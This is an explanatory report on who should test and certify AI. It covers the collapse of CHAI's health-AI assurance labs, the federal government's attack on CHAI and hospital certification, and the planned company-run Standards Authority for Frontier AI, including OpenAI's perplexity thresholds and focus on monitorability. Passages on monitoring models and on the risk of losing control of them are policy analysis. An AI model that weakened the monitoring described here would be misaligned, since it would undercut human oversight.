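The registry's biggest weakness is that developers decide what to publish. If five developers take the test and only the two with good results publish, hospitals will see only good results. The conflict-of-interest rules also mattered from the start, because Mount Sinai was an investor in BeeKeeperAI. CHAI's certification framework required disclosure of such interests. An investor in the testing company gains when it attracts more customers, which might encourage leniency, but doesn't necessarily gain when a particular product fails.

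BeeKeeperAI had no models to test when it launched. Its chief executive, Michael Blum, said that many start-ups were not ready and that another test could cause trouble for those already selling a product. The service also could not check how a model would perform on a particular hospital's patients.

In June CHAI announced four more partners, including Signal1, whose software helps hospitals track their AI tools. Most of this work was not independent testing. Anderson at first described this as a change of name, and told members that month that "the assurance labs are not dead". He later told Fierce Healthcare that the idea had been a misstep and had collapsed around the start of 2025. He said hospitals turned out to care more about monitoring models in use than about testing them before purchase. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful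 of models.

His explanation is plausible, since a test before purchase can't detect that a model will go wrong a year later. But it doesn't explain why CHAI waited months to tell the public, or make clear whether the 32 or so organisations that had shown interest in running laboratories knew of the change. In February 2026 CHAI was renaming the partner programme again and told partners to stop calling themselves certified.

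### The health department turns against CHAI

The network of laboratories was already defunct when HHS attacked CHAI in autumn 2025. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*, deputy secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico that the coalition did not speak for the department and could become a "cartel" that pressured start-ups to join. Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports his main objection, that nobody should feel compelled to submit work to competitors or to people "entangled with their competitors".

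O'Neill and Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, went further in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. They wrote that CHAI's ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial guidance, and that HHS would let no private group act as "an implicitly government-backed regulator". They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. On 8 October the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article and wrote that the government must not let CHAI build a "regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

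The complaint about the board was correct but outdated, because the two observers had left 15 months earlier. CHAI's web page had described the laboratories as "purely led by the private sector" and outside any government regulatory process. That description is hard to reconcile with a proposal that two federal officials had co-written and a department that had considered supporting rules.

Anderson said the attack surprised him. CHAI had met with several HHS agencies that year at the administration's request, and he had attended the launch of the AI Action Plan at the White House. He denied that CHAI was a gatekeeper and told members he was eager to learn more about the department's concerns. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the attack, and Horvitz stepped down from the board. Anderson said no hospitals or other care providers had left and several had joined.

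### A bad test or a biased examiner

Members raised most of the objections to the tests themselves. At the October 2024 meeting, one said that health AI products differ as much as a microwave, a boat and an aeroplane, which nobody would test in the same way. A laboratory that specialised in one kind of imaging model might test it well but attract too few customers to survive. Other members doubted that data from large hospitals would reflect rural patients. Better data, narrower claims and monitoring after purchase would address these problems, whoever ran the laboratories.

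Members of Congress and the health department mainly objected to who would be in charge. More accurate testing would not satisfy a start-up that has to give its product to a competitor, or a small company with no vote on the pass mark. It would help to bar laboratories from testing products that compete with their owners', and to give companies the right to choose another laboratory and to make an independent appeal. CHAI's published plans for the laboratories included no independent appeal procedure, and it discussed disclosure, which is weaker than a ban on testing competing products.

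The two kinds of objection overlap in the choice of data. If a hospital trains its own algorithm on its patients' records and then tests a rival's on similar records, the hospital's algorithm has an advantage even if the examiners are honest. This advantage is a practical reason to take the complaint about competitors seriously, though a laboratory could reduce it by testing both products on patients from elsewhere. The word "cartel" is harder to justify, because the planned network never opened and so could not keep any product out of hospitals.

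### Certifying hospitals instead of products

CHAI's largest recent project is with the Joint Commission, an independent organisation that accredits hospitals. The Commission announced the partnership on 11 June 2025 (Joint Commission, 2025), and the two organisations published voluntary guidance in September. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, lists the guidance's main subjects as governance, privacy and transparency, data security, reports of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias.

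The guidance led to detailed playbooks, which CHAI (2026) released on 27 May 2026 after workshops with more than 150 specialists. They cover eight subjects, including risk assessment, products from outside suppliers, and staff education and training. On 1 June, the Joint Commission (2026) launched a voluntary certificate for hospitals and health systems that can show they govern AI responsibly. Its requirements include monitoring, bias checks, and education and training. The certificate does not cover individual AI products.

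Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The system gives employees general lessons on AI and role-specific training, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification*. This is the coalition's clearest skills work, but it seems to be aimed at people who use or oversee AI, not at specialists who test it. Applicants also need working procedures before they apply, so a rural clinic would have much more to build than Hackensack Meridian did. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes a system with 18 hospitals and several AI committees set up before it used AI clinically.

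Certifying hospitals avoids the dispute over competitors because no company has to submit a product to a rival. But it doesn't solve the original problem, since a certified hospital may have good procedures for choosing a model and still lack independent evidence that the model works. Other groups have taken on some of this testing. The American Heart Association, for example, is developing a smaller laboratory with the company Dandelion Health to test models for heart and related diseases.

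In May, CHAI (2026) announced guidance advising states not to let AI automatically deny or end coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026) reported in July that CHAI would also help public health agencies evaluate generative AI. The federal rules remain unsettled, and in October 2026 the American Hospital Association was still advising the FDA on possible frameworks for medical devices that use generative AI, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

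## Standards bodies run by the AI companies

The health coalition began with two federal officials on its board. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, without officials, for the most advanced AI models. They founded an earlier joint group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Microsoft in 2023.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists the Forum's goals as promoting safety research, standards and independent evaluations, and producing best practices. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* adds the goal of sharing knowledge about risks with policymakers and academics. Futurum Group expected the Forum to develop standards in the hope of informing regulators and influencing regulation, as trade associations also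 do.

In 2023, the main condition for joining the Forum was developing and deploying frontier models, as the Forum defines them. Applicants also had to show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects. Universities, civil-liberties groups and independent evaluators such as METR can't meet the main condition, although NIST's consortium admitted all three kinds alongside OpenAI and Google. The Forum can consult outsiders, but only members have a right to be present when it decides what counts as good practice.

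None of these founding aims is to train testers or certify their skills. Published best practices could still help someone write a course.

### From a public proposal to a private plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel those that break them. FINRA gets its power from the government, which requires most brokerage firms to join and supervises FINRA through a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

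OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published plans too. According to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three men wanted independent outsiders to test models before release and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have.

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

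OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

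SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors is the closest of these to skills-building, since it requires deciding what an auditor needs to know, but the plan as reported includes no training.

In September, the working group had also not decided on membership rules, whether SAFA would run its own tests, or how it would divide them with CAISI, which already tests models under separate agreements. SAFA would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. The group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier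 AI*, noted that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

None of the three companies appears to have announced SAFA's launch by 2 December 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published two days earlier, OpenAI said it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, which it would probably know if SAFA were already working. OpenAI has confirmed the effort to build a standards body, but the details of what the body would do come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information.

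### What OpenAI wants to measure

OpenAI's statement suggests what the companies might argue about. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

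OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2.

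Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on human judges, but companies would need to agree on exactly how to calculate it because models divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, while another divides it into 200 pieces and gives each a probability of one in two. Both give the whole passage the same probability, but their perplexities are 4 and 2. Averaging per character instead of per piece would remove this difference.

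The choice of text is harder to settle. Test leakage is a risk here too, so someone other than the developers would have to choose the text. Perplexity is also a poor measure of any particular harm. A model could cross the threshold and be poor at attacking computer networks, or be good at it without crossing the threshold, so OpenAI is right to want other tests as well.

OpenAI has published its perplexity results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. Rivals can see how it measures progress, but they would have good reason to ask for a different text or formula that suited their models better.

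### The case for a company-run body

Supporters can point first to speed, since three companies can agree on a reporting form without waiting for Congress. Eleven weeks after Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to an Axios article carried by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). But SAFA had not launched in those eleven weeks either, and the companies would still need to agree on tests that might delay their own products.

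The companies also control access to unreleased models, and government testers have to negotiate for it. But companies can give outsiders access without running the body that judges the results. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have, and OpenAI has made a similar promise.

The argument about technical staff is the strongest of the three. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders worry CAISI has too little expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. Their companies would gain influence from a private alternative, but CAISI's $10 million annual budget makes the concern believable. The companies could also address it by paying for testers they do not control.

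SAFA might recruit some independent experts as scientific advisers. The working group discussed Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But 李 reported that the companies had not yet approached some of the people on their lists. An adviser's influence would depend on whether the companies could ignore the advice in private.

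### Who would choose the pass mark

The companies would be setting tests for their own products. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere company can prefer a test that its own model passes, just as the chatbot's owner had reason to prefer the narrower definition of a leak.

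SAFA's founders could reply that rivals have an interest in exposing one another's faults. Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test each other's models before release. This would make it harder for a company to hide a fault unique to its model, but would help much less with faults that all the models share, such as a missing safeguard. It would also show unreleased products to competitors, which is one reason NIST's consortium did not test such products.

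Enforcement is another weakness. A private body could expel a member that released a model too early, but the model would remain on sale. Amodei (2026) himself wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. He now wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and audits, and says only a law can ensure that every company complies.

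### Smaller rivals and competition law

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small developers can't. A hypothetical $2 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $20 billion a year, but 20% at a start-up with $10 million. Sacks was criticising proposed legislation, but the same applies to a private standard if customers or insurers demand it.

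The SAFA plan includes a threshold based on capability, which would spare most small firms. But safety advocates warn that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Some people in the industry also told The Information they were concerned that developers of open models who are outside SAFA at the start may later have to follow standards they had no part in writing. Giving those developers votes from the beginning would address this concern better than exempting them temporarily.

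The companies also face a legal risk, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver so that laboratories can discuss safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

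The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared method for counting leaks helps customers compare products and leaves each company free to release what it likes. A joint promise to delay new models is much harder to defend because it limits what customers can buy, even if the delay makes everyone safer. The 2004 statute at issue in the NSS Labs case might help with the shared method, but SAFA would struggle to meet the statute's conditions if three companies made the decisions.

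### No duty to the public

A public agency has to answer to elected officials and, within limits, release its records on request. SAFA would have neither obligation unless its founders wrote similar ones into its charter. It is unclear, for instance, whether a hospital that uses a model would see the incident reports SAFA collects about that model.

Government control doesn't guarantee openness, as officials showed when they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. A private body could promise to publish more, but its founders could withdraw that promise when a bad result threatened a product launch, and outsiders couldn't stop them. Zuckerberg rejects any common authority, public or private, and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. That avoids a cartel, but it would leave customers with a different definition of safety from each company.

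### Two alternatives

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes the first alternative, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditing firms. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so that auditing firms could not win work by promising to be lenient.

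The second is the voluntary accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, put a team in charge of those controls, have an outside party assess them, and name an independent committee of its board to receive reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

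| | SAFA, as planned | Clearinghouse | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test criteria | SAFA | Not assigned in the four main recommendations | The companies write shared standards |
| What outsiders examine | Frontier models before release | AI systems and the companies' safety claims | A company's safety practices |
| Who chooses the examiner | Undecided | The clearinghouse | Apparently the company |
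| Government's part | None | Oversees the auditing firms | Published the accord and may turn it into law |

The clearinghouse deals best with the conflict of interest that arises when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Its proposed standards cover who may carry out an audit, but not which tests a model has to pass. If the clearinghouse adopted SAFA's tests, the companies could not choose their auditors but would have written the tests those auditors use. NIST or a balanced standards committee could write the tests instead, with help from the companies' engineers.

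Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Their clearinghouse could suffer from the same political pressure. Opt-in fees are another weakness because the most careless developers have the least reason to pay them, unless a law or a large customer requires an accredited audit.

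The accord could start sooner because the companies have already signed it, but it requires less of them. An outside assessor could find that a company has a sound monitoring procedure without testing whether its newest model can help someone build a weapon. The report goes to the company's board, and the accord does not commit the company to publishing it. The Center for AI Safety thinks the commitments go little further than what leading developers were already promising.

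The companies' agreement to hold regular meetings may matter more. The Center for AI Safety suggests that it could serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. This protection would be weak, because a White House statement may discourage federal agencies from suing but does not change the law or prevent private lawsuits.

Both alternatives also need auditors who can keep up with AI development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accrediting auditors or asking them to report to a board committee will not create a good test where none exists, and the people best placed to develop one often work for the companies being audited.
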